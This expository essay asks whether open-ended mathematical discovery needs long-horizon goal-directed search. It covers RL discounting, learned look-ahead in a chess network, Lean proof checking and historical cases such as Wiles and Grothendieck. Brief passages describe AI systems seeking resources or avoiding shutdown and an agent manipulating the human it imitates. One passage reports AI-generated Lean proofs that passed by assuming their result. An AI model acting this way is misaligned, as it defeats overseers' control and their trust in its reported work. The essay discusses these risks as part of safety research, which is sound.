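# Does open-ended mathematical discovery require goal-directed search over long horizons?

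## The question and the terms it uses

Open-ended mathematical discovery means continuing to produce new and worthwhile questions, concepts and theorems, with no fixed final problem. Whether it requires goal-directed search over long horizons is an old question about how mathematicians work that is now also asked about AI. In September 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whether his model of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing us all. Yudkowsky replied that it ruled out very little, and the two then disagreed about how much theorem proving has in common with getting things done in the world.

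Much of the danger that AI safety researchers fear comes from systems that plan toward outcomes in the world, because having more resources and avoiding shutdown help achieve nearly any such outcome. If systems that don't plan this way can produce strong mathematics, people could have the mathematics without building systems that do.

### Scores, plans and horizons

Ngo's question combines three properties that a system can have separately. Some process may have shaped the system by keeping or strengthening whatever scored well. The system may plan, which means representing future steps and their results before choosing the present one. And it may have a long horizon, where the horizon is the number of steps, or the amount of time, between a choice and the result used to judge it.

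Evolution is a selection process. It generates variants and keeps those that score well, without planning or foreseeing where they lead. Bacteria that resist an antibiotic leave more descendants, so resistance spreads, though nothing in the process represents the resistant strain beforehand. In *Optimisation*, Raymond Douglas contrasts this with a hacker who looks for a way into a secure system by predicting what will succeed. Douglas also counts gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, as a selection process. It repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network in whatever direction improves the score. Gradient descent keeps no population of variants and culls nothing, as some readers of the essay objected, but it lacks foresight just as evolution does, and that is the feature that matters for Ngo's question.

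A traditional chess program plans without that kind of history, because programmers wrote it by hand. It builds a tree of possible moves and replies, rates the positions at the ends of the branches, and plays the move that leads to the best position it can force. The program plans toward a goal, but that goal concerns only the board. The tree contains only chess positions, so the program's options never include distracting the opponent or getting a faster computer.

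A long horizon does not require planning either. A player could keep a table of every position and move it has tried, with the average final result of the games that followed, and always pick the move with the best average. Its choices would depend on how games end, perhaps forty moves later. Marlos Machado's lecture notes on reinforcement learning define a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to an action. This player has no model and never represents a future move.

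However, optimizing a system for a score can produce one that plans ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine searches a tree of moves, but they tested the network without the search, so that it chose a move from a position in a single pass. They collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Then, one square at a time, they replaced the network's internal signals with signals from a slightly altered position and measured how far its confidence in the right move fell. When they did this to the square where the player's move after the current one would land, the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive of the 61 unrelated squares, the equivalent drop was from 50% to about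 37%. A simple probe, a small model that reads information out of a larger one, could identify that later move with 92% accuracy.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found the same network processing positions up to seven moves ahead (counting each player's turn as a move), though this varied a great deal with the position. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that call for calculation, which favors the finding, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Still, the result means that we cannot rule out planning in a system merely because a score shaped it and no search program runs on top of it.

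### Measuring the horizon

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has an exact way to express how far ahead a choice must answer for itself. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, has the agent maximize the expected value of a weighted sum of the rewards that follow a choice:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

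Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. A reward fifty steps away therefore keeps about half a percent of its value with γ = 0.9 and about 60% with γ = 0.99. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, and people often use that figure as a rough length for the horizon. With γ = 1 every reward counts in full, and the total stays finite in a task that ends, such as an attempt at a proof.

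When γ = 0, every reward after r₀ drops out and the agent is myopic, meaning it judges each step only by its immediate result. For example, to rewrite x² + 6x + 5 as (x + 3)² − 4, one first adds and subtracts 9, which makes the expression longer. A myopic agent rewarded for shortening the expression would never take that step.

Sutton and Barto advise against trying to fix this by rewarding intermediate steps that look useful. They write that a chess learner should be rewarded only for winning, because if it is also rewarded for captures, it may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Similarly, a prover rewarded for each lemma, an intermediate statement proved for use in a longer proof, could pile up lemmas that don't contribute to any larger result.

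The usual solution is a value function, a learned estimate of how likely the present position is to lead to success. Suppose a prover gets a reward of 1 for a finished proof and nothing otherwise, with γ = 1. The expected sum of rewards from any position is then the probability of finishing the proof from there. A program with a good estimate of that probability can look only one step ahead, move to the position with the highest value, and still act with a great deal of foresight, because the estimate accounts for the later steps. So we can't judge a system's foresight from how many steps it looks ahead unless we also know what its score measures.

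Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, base a safety proposal on this gap. Training optimizes each step only for immediate approval, and the people giving approval consider the long-term consequences. This should remove any incentive for the agent to act now to set up a later reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent whose task is to imitate a human. An agent that cared about later scores might give the human an overly simple plan, because a human carrying out a simple plan is easier to imitate, but an agent with γ = 0 would gain nothing by doing so.

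A system's training horizon can also differ from how far it looks ahead at run time. Leela's training ultimately depends on who won the game, dozens of moves later, while the look-ahead that Cruz found inside the network extends no further than seven moves.

### Where a goal can sit

A system is goal-directed when it chooses steps to reach a particular outcome and changes them when obstacles arise. Alignment writers often call a system that selects actions by their predicted consequences a "consequentialist", a usage unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. Yudkowsky's entry on *Optimization* illustrates the idea with chess. Someone playing against Magnus Carlsen can predict that they will lose much more easily than they can predict his moves.

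*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a numerical measure based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that ascribing a goal to something is a useful way of predicting its behavior. Roughly, it measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that any such number depends on the researcher's prior assumptions about goals and agents, and so shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Examining the system's internal states does not solve the problem, since someone still has to interpret them. The objection seems sound, but it is more a reason to use the term carefully than to abandon it. A claim that something is goal-directed should specify the goal and which part of the arrangement has it.

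In AI mathematics, there are four places to look for a goal. The *training signal* may reward finished proofs, and so favor whatever habits lead to them. A *run-time search* may explore proof steps until it reaches a particular statement. The *harness*, the program that gives a model tools, memory, helpers and repeated attempts, may keep the same target for weeks while each call to the model lasts minutes. A team of AI agents can do the same by dividing the work. The *people* pick the problem, notice which failures look promising and decide when to stop. A rough test for locating a goal is to ask what someone would have to modify to give the system a different target. Often the goal is in more than one place, with a different horizon in each. For example, a model that answers one narrow question at a time, with no memory of the last, can be part of a months-long effort to prove a theorem.

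It also matters whether a goal concerns mathematics or the world outside it. Proving a given statement is a goal within mathematics, while gaining computing power is a goal about the world. A program whose only possible moves are proof steps has no way to pursue the second kind of goal as a means to the first. The separation is weaker for an agent that can run code and rent machines, because gaining computing power is then a sensible intermediate step toward a proof.

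### Proving, conjecturing and building theories

"Progress in mathematics" covers at least three kinds of work: finding conjectures, building theories, and proving given statements. The four-color problem has examples of all three. Francis Guthrie posed the problem in 1852, when he was coloring a map of the counties of England and guessed that four colors are enough for any map. In 1912 George Birkhoff introduced the chromatic polynomial, a formula that counts the ways to color a map with a given number of colors. It did not settle the problem, but it grew into a theory of its own. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved Guthrie's conjecture, using a computer to enumerate the cases.

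Success is harder to judge for conjectures than for proofs, and harder still for theories. A proof is right or wrong. One can test a conjecture against examples, but this doesn't show whether it is worth anyone's time. A theory's value depends on what other people do with it, sometimes decades later. Open-ended discovery needs proofs, conjectures and theories, so evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

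| Distinction | Cases | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A score shaped the system; people wrote its rules | How did its behavior come about? |
| Planning | Present; absent | Does it represent later steps before it chooses this one? |
| Horizon | From one step (γ = 0) to a whole proof or research program | How far off is the result that judges the choice? |
| Place of the goal | Training signal; run-time search; harness or team; people | What would someone have to change to change the target? |
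| Subject of the goal | Mathematics; the world | Does the target concern anything outside the mathematics? |
| Mathematical task | Proving; conjecturing; building a theory | Does the work start from a statement, or must it find one? |

### Formal proof and cheap checking

Mathematicians normally write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that a colleague can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, so a computer can check it. The software that does this is called a proof assistant, and Lean is the most important one for recent AI work. As *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains, a user states a theorem in Lean's language and writes commands called tactics, such as one that applies the rule that a ≤ b and b ≤ c together give a ≤ c. Lean compiles the tactics into a single object, the proof term, and a small component called the kernel checks that term against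 the rules of logic.

Only the kernel needs to be trustworthy. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out, the kernel rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces. It applies the same rules whether a person or a program wrote the proof. A blind process can therefore contribute to mathematics without being trusted.

Checking is also fast. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. One independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

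A proof that compiles in Lean may still not establish the intended result. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs from one test of a model because they relied on a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. This shortcut is easy to catch, since Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem. A mistaken formal statement is harder to catch. The kernel can certify a proof of the statement but, as *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) warns, it cannot detect that the statement is the wrong one. People have to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. They also have to judge whether the result is significant, which *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) leaves to human readers.

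All this makes mathematics unusually well suited to discovery without plans. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* contrasts processes that can try many candidates and keep the best with processes that get one path and must steer well along it, like a guided missile. The less time and effort it takes to evaluate a candidate, the less steering a process needs, and if evaluation took none, the process could try everything. A prover with Lean can discard millions of failures and keep one success, while a biologist who waits months for each experiment can try far fewer candidates.

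Lean's kernel can check whether the steps of an unfinished proof are legal, but not whether they will lead to a complete proof. With just ten legal choices at each step, there are 10^50 sequences of fifty steps, so something has to narrow the search, such as a value function, a plan or a person's hunch. No comparable checker exists for the worth of a conjecture or a theory.

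## Plans and accidents in human mathematics before AI

Before computers could search for proofs, people had to narrow the search themselves. Some pursued one goal for many years, and others made major discoveries while working on something else. Their goals were mostly mathematical, but they also wanted jobs, recognition and company, which affected what they worked on.

### Three plans that worked

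Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book in the seventeenth century, and Andrew Wiles found it in a public library when he was ten. In *Solving Fermat*, an interview for the American television series NOVA, Wiles says that he put the problem aside when he became a researcher because the only techniques for it were 130 years old and did not seem to get to its root. At Cambridge he worked instead on elliptic curves, which are defined by certain cubic equations, and on Iwasawa theory, a set of tools in number theory.

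Meanwhile, other people connected elliptic curves to Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1955 Yutaka Taniyama posed problems that led to the conjecture that every elliptic curve is modular, meaning it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. In 1984, according to the Abel Prize (2016) citation, Gerhard Frey noticed that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce an elliptic curve that seemed not to be modular. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet completed the proof that such a curve could not be modular, so a proof of Taniyama's conjecture would also prove Fermat's theorem. Most experts thought the conjecture was out of reach. Wiles heard Ribet's news over iced tea that summer and dropped his other research.

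NOVA's documentary *The Proof* (1997) covers the next eight years. Wiles spent about two years looking for a strategy. After three years, he had reduced the problem to counting two kinds of object and showing that the counts agree. He needed a particular formula to finish the count, but months of work with Iwasawa theory failed to produce it. In the summer of 1991, his former supervisor, John Coates, told him about a new paper by Matthias Flach, and Wiles switched to extending Flach's method. In May 1993, a sentence in a paper by Barry Mazur gave him a way to handle the last few families of curves. He announced the proof that June, but a colleague, Nick Katz, found a gap in the part built on Flach's method. In September 1994, Wiles saw that the obstacle in Flach's method was what would make his abandoned Iwasawa approach work.

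Wiles kept the same goal and changed methods when they failed, so his work was goal-directed by any definition. But he worked without knowing the whole route to a proof. He told NOVA that the methods he needed might not exist for another hundred years. Taniyama's conjecture attracted him partly because partial results would be worthwhile mathematics even if he never finished. He kept the project secret to protect his concentration, and when he needed Katz to check the argument, he disguised the checking as a graduate course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves". The students didn't know what the calculations were for, and they drifted away until only Katz was left.

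The classification of the finite simple groups needed hundreds of people. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries that can be combined and undone, and the simple groups are the ones that do not break down into smaller groups, much as primes do not factor. Under the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed identifying a simple group from a small part of it, the elements that commute with a chosen element of order two. In lectures in Chicago in 1972, Daniel Gorenstein presented a 16-step plan for the whole classification.

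Aschbacher (2016), who proved much of the theorem, recalls in *Daniel Gorenstein* that some senior group theorists regarded Gorenstein's plan as science fiction, but that it turned out to be remarkably close to the eventual proof. Solomon (1995), another participant, writes in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* that important points of the plan were obsolete within months. He also writes that in 1972 no leading group theorist except Gorenstein expected the classification to be finished that century, and that by 1976 almost everyone thought the problem was effectively solved. The two accounts are compatible because the plan's outline lasted better than its steps. For example, Gorenstein foresaw that the argument would have to switch from the prime 2 to another prime, and suggested 3. The final proof does switch, but choosing the prime takes more care. The plan also supplied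 problems that Gorenstein gave to other people, along with ideas for attacking them.

Gorenstein was less good at judging when the classification was finished. He dated its completion to February 1981, after 5,000 to 10,000 journal pages in 300 to 500 papers. In 1989 group theorists noticed that an unpublished 800-page typescript by Geoff Mason had left some cases untreated. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not publish a full treatment until 2004, according to Solomon's *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*.

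Mathematicians could find a new group by accident, but not a proof that the list was complete. They discovered 21 new sporadic groups between 1965 and about 1975. Gorenstein (1978), in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, compared this search to experimental physics, where any plausible direction is worth exploring and the process is somewhat haphazard. He wrote that classification, by contrast, has to be systematic.

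The third plan concerned three-dimensional spaces. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether every finite three-dimensional space without a boundary, in which every loop can shrink to a point, is a three-dimensional sphere. In the 1970s William Thurston made a broader conjecture, geometrization, which says that every such space, with or without the loop condition, can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries. In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced a way to attack both, the Ricci flow:

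∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)

Here g specifies distances in the space and Ric(g) measures its curvature. The flow evens out curvature much as heat spreads through metal. Hamilton used it to prove that a space with positive Ricci curvature everywhere can be deformed into one of constant positive curvature. In other spaces, the flow can pinch a neck down to nothing before it finishes. Hamilton planned to stop the flow just before that, cut the neck, cap the ends and restart the flow, repeating this until only standard pieces remained.

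Hamilton worked on this plan for two decades but could not rule out one kind of pinching. Grigori Perelman, working largely alone in St. Petersburg, ruled it out in the first of three papers he posted between November 2002 and July 2003, using a quantity he had found that never decreases along the flow. He then carried out the surgery, completing Hamilton's plan. When Perelman turned down a million-dollar prize in 2010, he said that Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own.

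### Three discoveries nobody was aiming at

Complex numbers came out of an attempt to solve equations with ordinary ones. In 1545 Girolamo Cardano published a formula for cubic equations, which Scipione del Ferro and Niccolò Tartaglia had found before him. For x³ = 15x + 4 it gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

The equation has the ordinary solution x = 4, but the formula involves the square root of a negative number. Cardano had met such roots elsewhere and called them as subtle as they were useless. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli calculated with them anyway. He found that (2 + √−1)³ = 2 + √−121, so the two cube roots in the formula are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4.

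Neither Cardano nor Bombelli set out to extend the number system, but anyone who kept looking for a general cubic formula would eventually have run into complex numbers. Nineteenth-century mathematicians proved that many cubics with three real solutions cannot be solved by a formula that uses only real radicals. Bombelli needed only to pursue a short-range goal and tolerate an odd intermediate step.

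The goal of proving Euclid's parallel postulate hindered the discovery of non-Euclidean geometry. The postulate amounts to the claim that through a point off a given line there is exactly one line that never meets it. For two thousand years people tried to prove this from Euclid's other assumptions. In 1733 Giovanni Saccheri assumed that it was false and looked for a contradiction. He derived much of what we now call hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, but rejected it as repugnant to the nature of the straight line.

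János Bolyai also began by trying to prove the postulate, but by 1823 he had turned to developing the new geometry for its own sake. He published in 1832, without knowing that Nikolai Lobachevsky had published much the same theory in 1829. Carl Friedrich Gauss had reached similar conclusions but did not publish them. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed that the new geometry is consistent if Euclid's is, so the proof that Saccheri wanted could not exist. Saccheri had many of the new geometry's theorems a century early, but he did not discover it because he was still trying to refute them.

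The meeting between Hugh Montgomery and Freeman Dyson took about five minutes. In April 1972 Montgomery visited the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to show a colleague his work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose positions are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found evidence that the density of pairs of zeros a distance u apart, measured in units of the average gap, is

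1 − (sin πu / πu)²

This is close to 0 when u is small, so the zeros seldom lie close together. Montgomery recalls in *Dyson and Montgomery's fortuitous meeting over tea* that he did not want to bother Dyson, a physicist, but another mathematician dragged him across the room. Dyson recognized the formula at once from random matrices, arrays of random numbers that physicists had used since the 1950s to model the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei.

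The conversation gave number theorists a reason to test predictions from random matrices, though it proved nothing. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *From Prime Numbers to Nuclear Physics and Beyond*, Andrew Odlyzko's calculation of eight million zeros in 1989 confirmed the match. Two physicists, Jon Keating and Nina Snaith, later used random matrices to predict a sequence of constants describing the zeta function. Number theorists had known only the first two and had a conjecture for the third. Knowledge of the connection took time to spread. Goldston (2004), in *Notes on Pair Correlation of Zeros and Prime Numbers*, says that when he came across Montgomery's paper in 1977, he was probably the only person at Berkeley to read it.

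All of these people had a goal. Bombelli wanted to make sense of a formula for cubics, Saccheri wanted to vindicate Euclid, and Montgomery was studying the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Their discoveries were accidents only in the sense that they weren't aiming for them.

### The Weil conjectures: a plan and a way around it

André Weil's conjectures of 1949 concern the number of solutions of polynomial equations in finite number systems, such as the whole numbers modulo 5. For a curve over a system with q elements, the last and hardest of the conjectures gives the bound

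|N − (q + 1)| ≤ 2g√q

where N is the number of points on the curve (including points at infinity) and g, the genus, measures its complexity. An elliptic curve has g = 1, so modulo 5 it must have between 2 and 10 points. This is the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for such equations. Weil had proved it for curves in the 1940s, having worked on it while in prison in Rouen over his military service, and Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary method. The conjectures extended the statement to equations in any number of variables.

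Weil suggested that the proof should come from a version of cohomology, a tool that topologists use to extract algebraic information from shapes, but no suitable version existed for finite number systems. Alexander Grothendieck set out to build one, and by the mid-1960s he and his collaborators had developed étale cohomology and used it to prove most of the conjectures. To prove the last one, he formulated what he called the standard conjectures, from which it would follow almost automatically.

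Nobody managed to prove the standard conjectures. In 1973 Grothendieck's former student Pierre Deligne proved the last Weil conjecture without them. He used étale cohomology, but he also studied whole families of equations at once and borrowed a technique that Robert Rankin had applied to modular forms in 1939. Deligne later said that Grothendieck did not care about the proof because it used a trick.

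Grothendieck's plan produced the tool Deligne needed to start, but Grothendieck misjudged the last stage. Deligne had the same goal and was free to borrow a method from another field. Rankin had developed that method while working on a different problem, ten years before Weil stated his conjectures.

Grothendieck described his way of working in a memoir from the 1980s. In a passage quoted by nLab, an online reference for mathematicians, he compared the unknown to hard ground that the sea surrounds so gradually that nothing seems to happen. The method is to develop general theory in small, natural steps until the problem dissolves. Grothendieck took these steps toward a goal more than a decade away. In 1958 he told the International Congress of Mathematicians that the Weil conjectures had prompted his search for a new cohomology.

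The mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre doubted that Grothendieck's approach worked everywhere. In a 1986 letter, excerpted in The Big Questions' *The Generalist* (2014), he described it as dissolving a problem in a rising tide of general theories. He asked whether Grothendieck had left mathematics because he realized that the method could not solve some problems. Serre doubted that it worked for modular forms, for example, the field from which Deligne took his trick.

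### What mathematicians say about their own work

Poincaré gave the most famous account of an unplanned idea in *L'Invention Mathématique* (1908), where he described his work of about 1880 on what he named Fuchsian functions. He had spent two weeks trying to prove that no such functions could exist. One night he drank black coffee and could not sleep, and he says that ideas collided until pairs interlocked (the passage is reprinted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré*). By morning he had shown that a class of the functions did exist. Later, as he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances with his mind on other things, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were those of non-Euclidean geometry.

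Poincaré proposed that the unconscious mind forms many combinations of ideas, and that only those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. But he insisted that this process produces nothing useful without conscious work beforehand, which determines what goes into the combinations, and conscious work afterward to check the result.

Jacques Hadamard, in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), built on this account and separated preparation, incubation and sudden insight from the later work of checking. He considered more ordinary explanations of incubation, such as that the mind needs rest or time to forget a bad approach, but thought they could not explain Poincaré's experience. Whichever explanation is right, incubation is weak evidence for mathematics without goals, because the person has usually chosen the problem and worked hard on it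 first. At most, incubation means that someone can make progress toward a goal without consciously planning the next step.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos was more interested in where concepts come from. In his *Proofs and Refutations*, first published in 1963–64, a teacher and students discuss Leonhard Euler's formula V − E + F = 2 for the vertices, edges and faces of a polyhedron. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a square picture frame with slanted corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) distinguishes global counterexamples, which refute the conjecture, from local ones, which refute only a step of the proof. Lakatos's students respond to both kinds by finding which step fails and adding the missing condition to the theorem, and these conditions become new concepts.

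The students in Lakatos's dialogue arrive at new concepts while trying to save a theorem, without ever planning them. Lakatos argued that uniform convergence, a standard idea in analysis, had emerged this way from a flawed proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1821. However, the dialogue is a reconstruction, and the actual history, which Lakatos put in the footnotes, is messier.

Mathematicians also differ in how much they want a goal. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay from around 2000, Gowers divides them into those who understand mathematics in order to solve problems and those who solve problems in order to understand mathematics. He quotes the geometer Michael Atiyah, a theory builder, who said he had never started with a particular goal "except the goal of understanding mathematics". Atiyah moved around the subject, talked to people and followed up whatever emerged.

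Timothy Gowers himself is a problem solver, and he argues that problem solving accumulates too. In 1947 Paul Erdős considered N points with every pair joined by a red or blue line, and asked how large N can be before some k points must have all their connections in one color. Color the lines at random. The expected number of single-colored sets of k points is

C(N, k) · 2^(1 − k(k−1)/2)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from N. If this is less than 1, some coloring has no such set, and a short calculation shows that this happens when N is about 2^(k/2). Gowers says that the result became famous because it showed people how to use randomness in other problems. Erdős didn't need to know which ones.

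In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston argues that mathematicians produce human understanding rather than theorems. He draws part of his evidence from his own career. As a young man he proved major theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, so quickly that others left the field and advised students to stay out, though he thought plenty of good questions remained. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his way of thinking and published fewer of the theorems he could prove. This left room for others, and the field grew. If Thurston is right, a count of theorems is a poor measure of either planned or unplanned work.

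### Can a community progress without a planner?

One interpretation of this history is that mathematicians plan individually but not as a community. Each chooses a problem they might be able to solve in a few years, and colleagues judge the result by whether it is interesting now. Proved theorems remain true, so somebody with a different aim can use them a century later, even if nobody foresaw that use.

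Non-Euclidean geometry is the best example of a long mathematical development that nobody planned. Saccheri wanted to defend Euclid in 1733. Bolyai and Lobachevsky developed the geometry he had rejected, Poincaré recognized it in his functions around 1880, and Thurston used it in the 1970s to understand three-dimensional spaces. This led Thurston to the geometrization conjecture, which Perelman proved in 2003 using Hamilton's Ricci flow. Nobody in 1733 could have stated the result that was proved 270 years later. Bolyai, Lobachevsky and Gauss also reached much the same ideas independently, which suggests that the discovery did not depend on any one person's plan. Thurston compares mathematicians to a soccer team. He says that when a group advances with a set of ideas, somebody will almost inevitably prove the theorems in its path, but it is hard to predict who.

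The opposing interpretation is that each decisive step required someone to pursue a distant aim for years. Thurston's account also supports this interpretation, because he says that geometrization was in no group's path and went against thirty years of trends in topology. Ribet proved that Taniyama's conjecture implies Fermat's Last Theorem, but he did not consider trying to prove the conjecture. A community without a planner can also neglect a promising area, as mathematicians did with foliations. Mathematicians need jobs and colleagues, and both needs discourage them from spending seven years on a problem that everyone else considers hopeless.

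This second interpretation does not hold for every decisive step. Dyson's contribution took minutes, and Montgomery, telling the story nearly thirty years later, supposed that somebody else would have seen the connection by then. Wiles's proof of Fermat's theorem depended on an idea from Frey, who had not spent years trying to prove the theorem. Wiles had the right skills only because he had specialized in the two relevant subjects while he had set Fermat aside, which the Abel Prize biography calls a twist of fate. Even Gorenstein became a group theorist partly by accident. He had planned to spend 1957–58 working on algebraic geometry at Cornell, but his collaborator was in a car crash, so he continued with a group problem he had met while consulting on cryptography.

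The weaker claim that some steps would have taken much longer without a person who persisted is more plausible. The long plans were made of parts that were valuable on their own. Wiles chose a target with this property, and Gorenstein pointed out that most of the major results on simple groups would stand whether or not anyone finished the classification. When partial results are worth having, short-range judgment can guide much of a project. People use their sense of what is interesting somewhat like the value function described earlier, to judge, imperfectly, which positions are likely to be fruitful. The distant aim matters most for the parts that nobody would otherwise work on, such as the last untreated cases of a classification.

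So long-run progress does not require anyone to plan the long run. But even the people with the shortest plans in this history looked well beyond the immediate result of each step. The cases are therefore evidence about the need for very distant goals, and provide little evidence about whether mathematics could do without planning altogether.

### Missing failures and selective memory

All of this evidence comes from a biased sample. Wiles's seven years are famous because he succeeded. Peter Sarnak told NOVA that, during those years, a colleague might have guessed Wiles had gone quiet because he had run out of ideas. Most mathematicians who work for years on a great problem and fail get little public attention, so we can't estimate how often pursuing a long-held aim succeeds.

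A few failures are on record because the people were already well known. Weil and Gowers each had ability, persistence and a clear distant goal, but did not reach it. Weil put great effort into the original Riemann hypothesis and dreamed of revealing a proof in 1959, a hundred years after Riemann stated the hypothesis. In a 1979 interview he said that he had gradually given up. Gowers spent many months trying to improve the upper bound in the coloring problem above from 4^k to b^k for some b below 4. Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe succeeded in 2023.

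The accidents are a biased sample too. People retell the story of the tea in Princeton because the meeting was unlikely and fruitful. Nobody can list the conversations that would have connected two fields but never took place. Poincaré remembered the omnibus at Coutances, but he would have had little reason to remember the journeys on which nothing occurred to him. He did admit that sudden ideas sometimes turn out to be wrong even when they feel certain.

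Later accounts also make people's motives look tidier than they were. Poincaré was recalling events from nearly thirty years before. For a long time textbooks said that Ernst Kummer invented his ideal numbers in the 1840s to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which would make them a byproduct of a grand aim. In the 1970s Harold Edwards argued from the original sources that Kummer cared more about the higher reciprocity laws. Thurston's essay was a reply to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that criticized how he had published his work, which gave him a reason to present it as he did. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget this. It also acknowledges that it tends to tell the history through famous names.

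That habit makes the second interpretation look stronger than it is, because a story about a great mathematician tends to emphasize a lifelong aim and leave out most of the hundreds of people who supplied the parts. A fair comparison would start with mathematicians when they chose their problems, record how far ahead each was aiming, and follow all of them for decades, including those who gave up.

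## Machine proof search and its limits, 1956 to 1996

Programs leave a better record of their searches than mathematicians do. Anyone can read the rule that chose each step, and failed runs are as easy to count as successful ones. The best-known provers written between 1956 and 1996 did not learn from experience, so any guidance came from the people who wrote and ran them.

### Listing every proof

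In principle, a machine needs no goal to prove theorems. A program could write out every possible string of symbols in order of length, check whether each one is a valid proof, and list the last line of each one that is. Every provable statement would eventually appear on the list, but someone waiting for a statement that had no proof would wait forever. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first theorem provers, called this kind of search the British Museum algorithm, after the joke that monkeys at typewriters would eventually produce every book in the museum.

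The obstacle is computing time. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, estimates that the time needed to check a proof grows only as the square of its length. But the number of possible strings doubles with every extra bit. The program would have to go through roughly 10^301 shorter strings before it reached a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text. Most of the theorems it listed along the way would be worthless, such as long combinations of 0 = 0 and 1 = 1.

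A practical prover builds only legal steps, but the number of possible paths still multiplies with each step. If the prover has 10 choices at each step and the proof takes 20 steps, there are 10^20 paths of that length, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only three steps deeper in the same time.

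Now suppose someone gives the program three lemmas that the proof reaches after steps 5, 10 and 15. The program then does four short searches instead of one long one. Each has 10^5 paths, so the total is 4 × 10^5 paths, which take less than a thousandth of a second to search. With four evenly spaced lemmas, the total would be 5 × 10^4.

All of the saving comes from the lemmas, and the example doesn't specify who supplies them. Without them, the program would reach 100,000 statements after five steps, with no basis for choosing among them. Continuing from all of them would bring the search back to 10^20 paths.

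However, the program doesn't need to be given the exact lemmas. Suppose it used a scoring rule to keep only the best 1,000 statements after steps 5, 10 and 15. If these always included a statement on the way to the proof, the program would try about 3 × 10^8 paths, which would take a third of a second. Applying such a rule requires no plan, and the rule can be wrong about 999 of the statements it keeps each time. But at the second and third selections, it has to choose 1,000 statements from 100 million and include one that leads to the proof. Whether proof search needs planning therefore depends partly on whether a rule that good can be found without planning.

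### How much a better method could save

In a March 1956 letter, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) asked how far a machine could improve on searching for a proof by trying every string of symbols. He defined φ(n) as the number of steps the best possible machine needs, on the hardest formula, to determine whether the formula has a proof of n symbols. The number of steps needed to try every string grows exponentially with n. If φ(n) grew only like kn or kn², for some constant k, Gödel wrote, machines could entirely replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from formulating the axioms. A mathematician could choose a very large n, and if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

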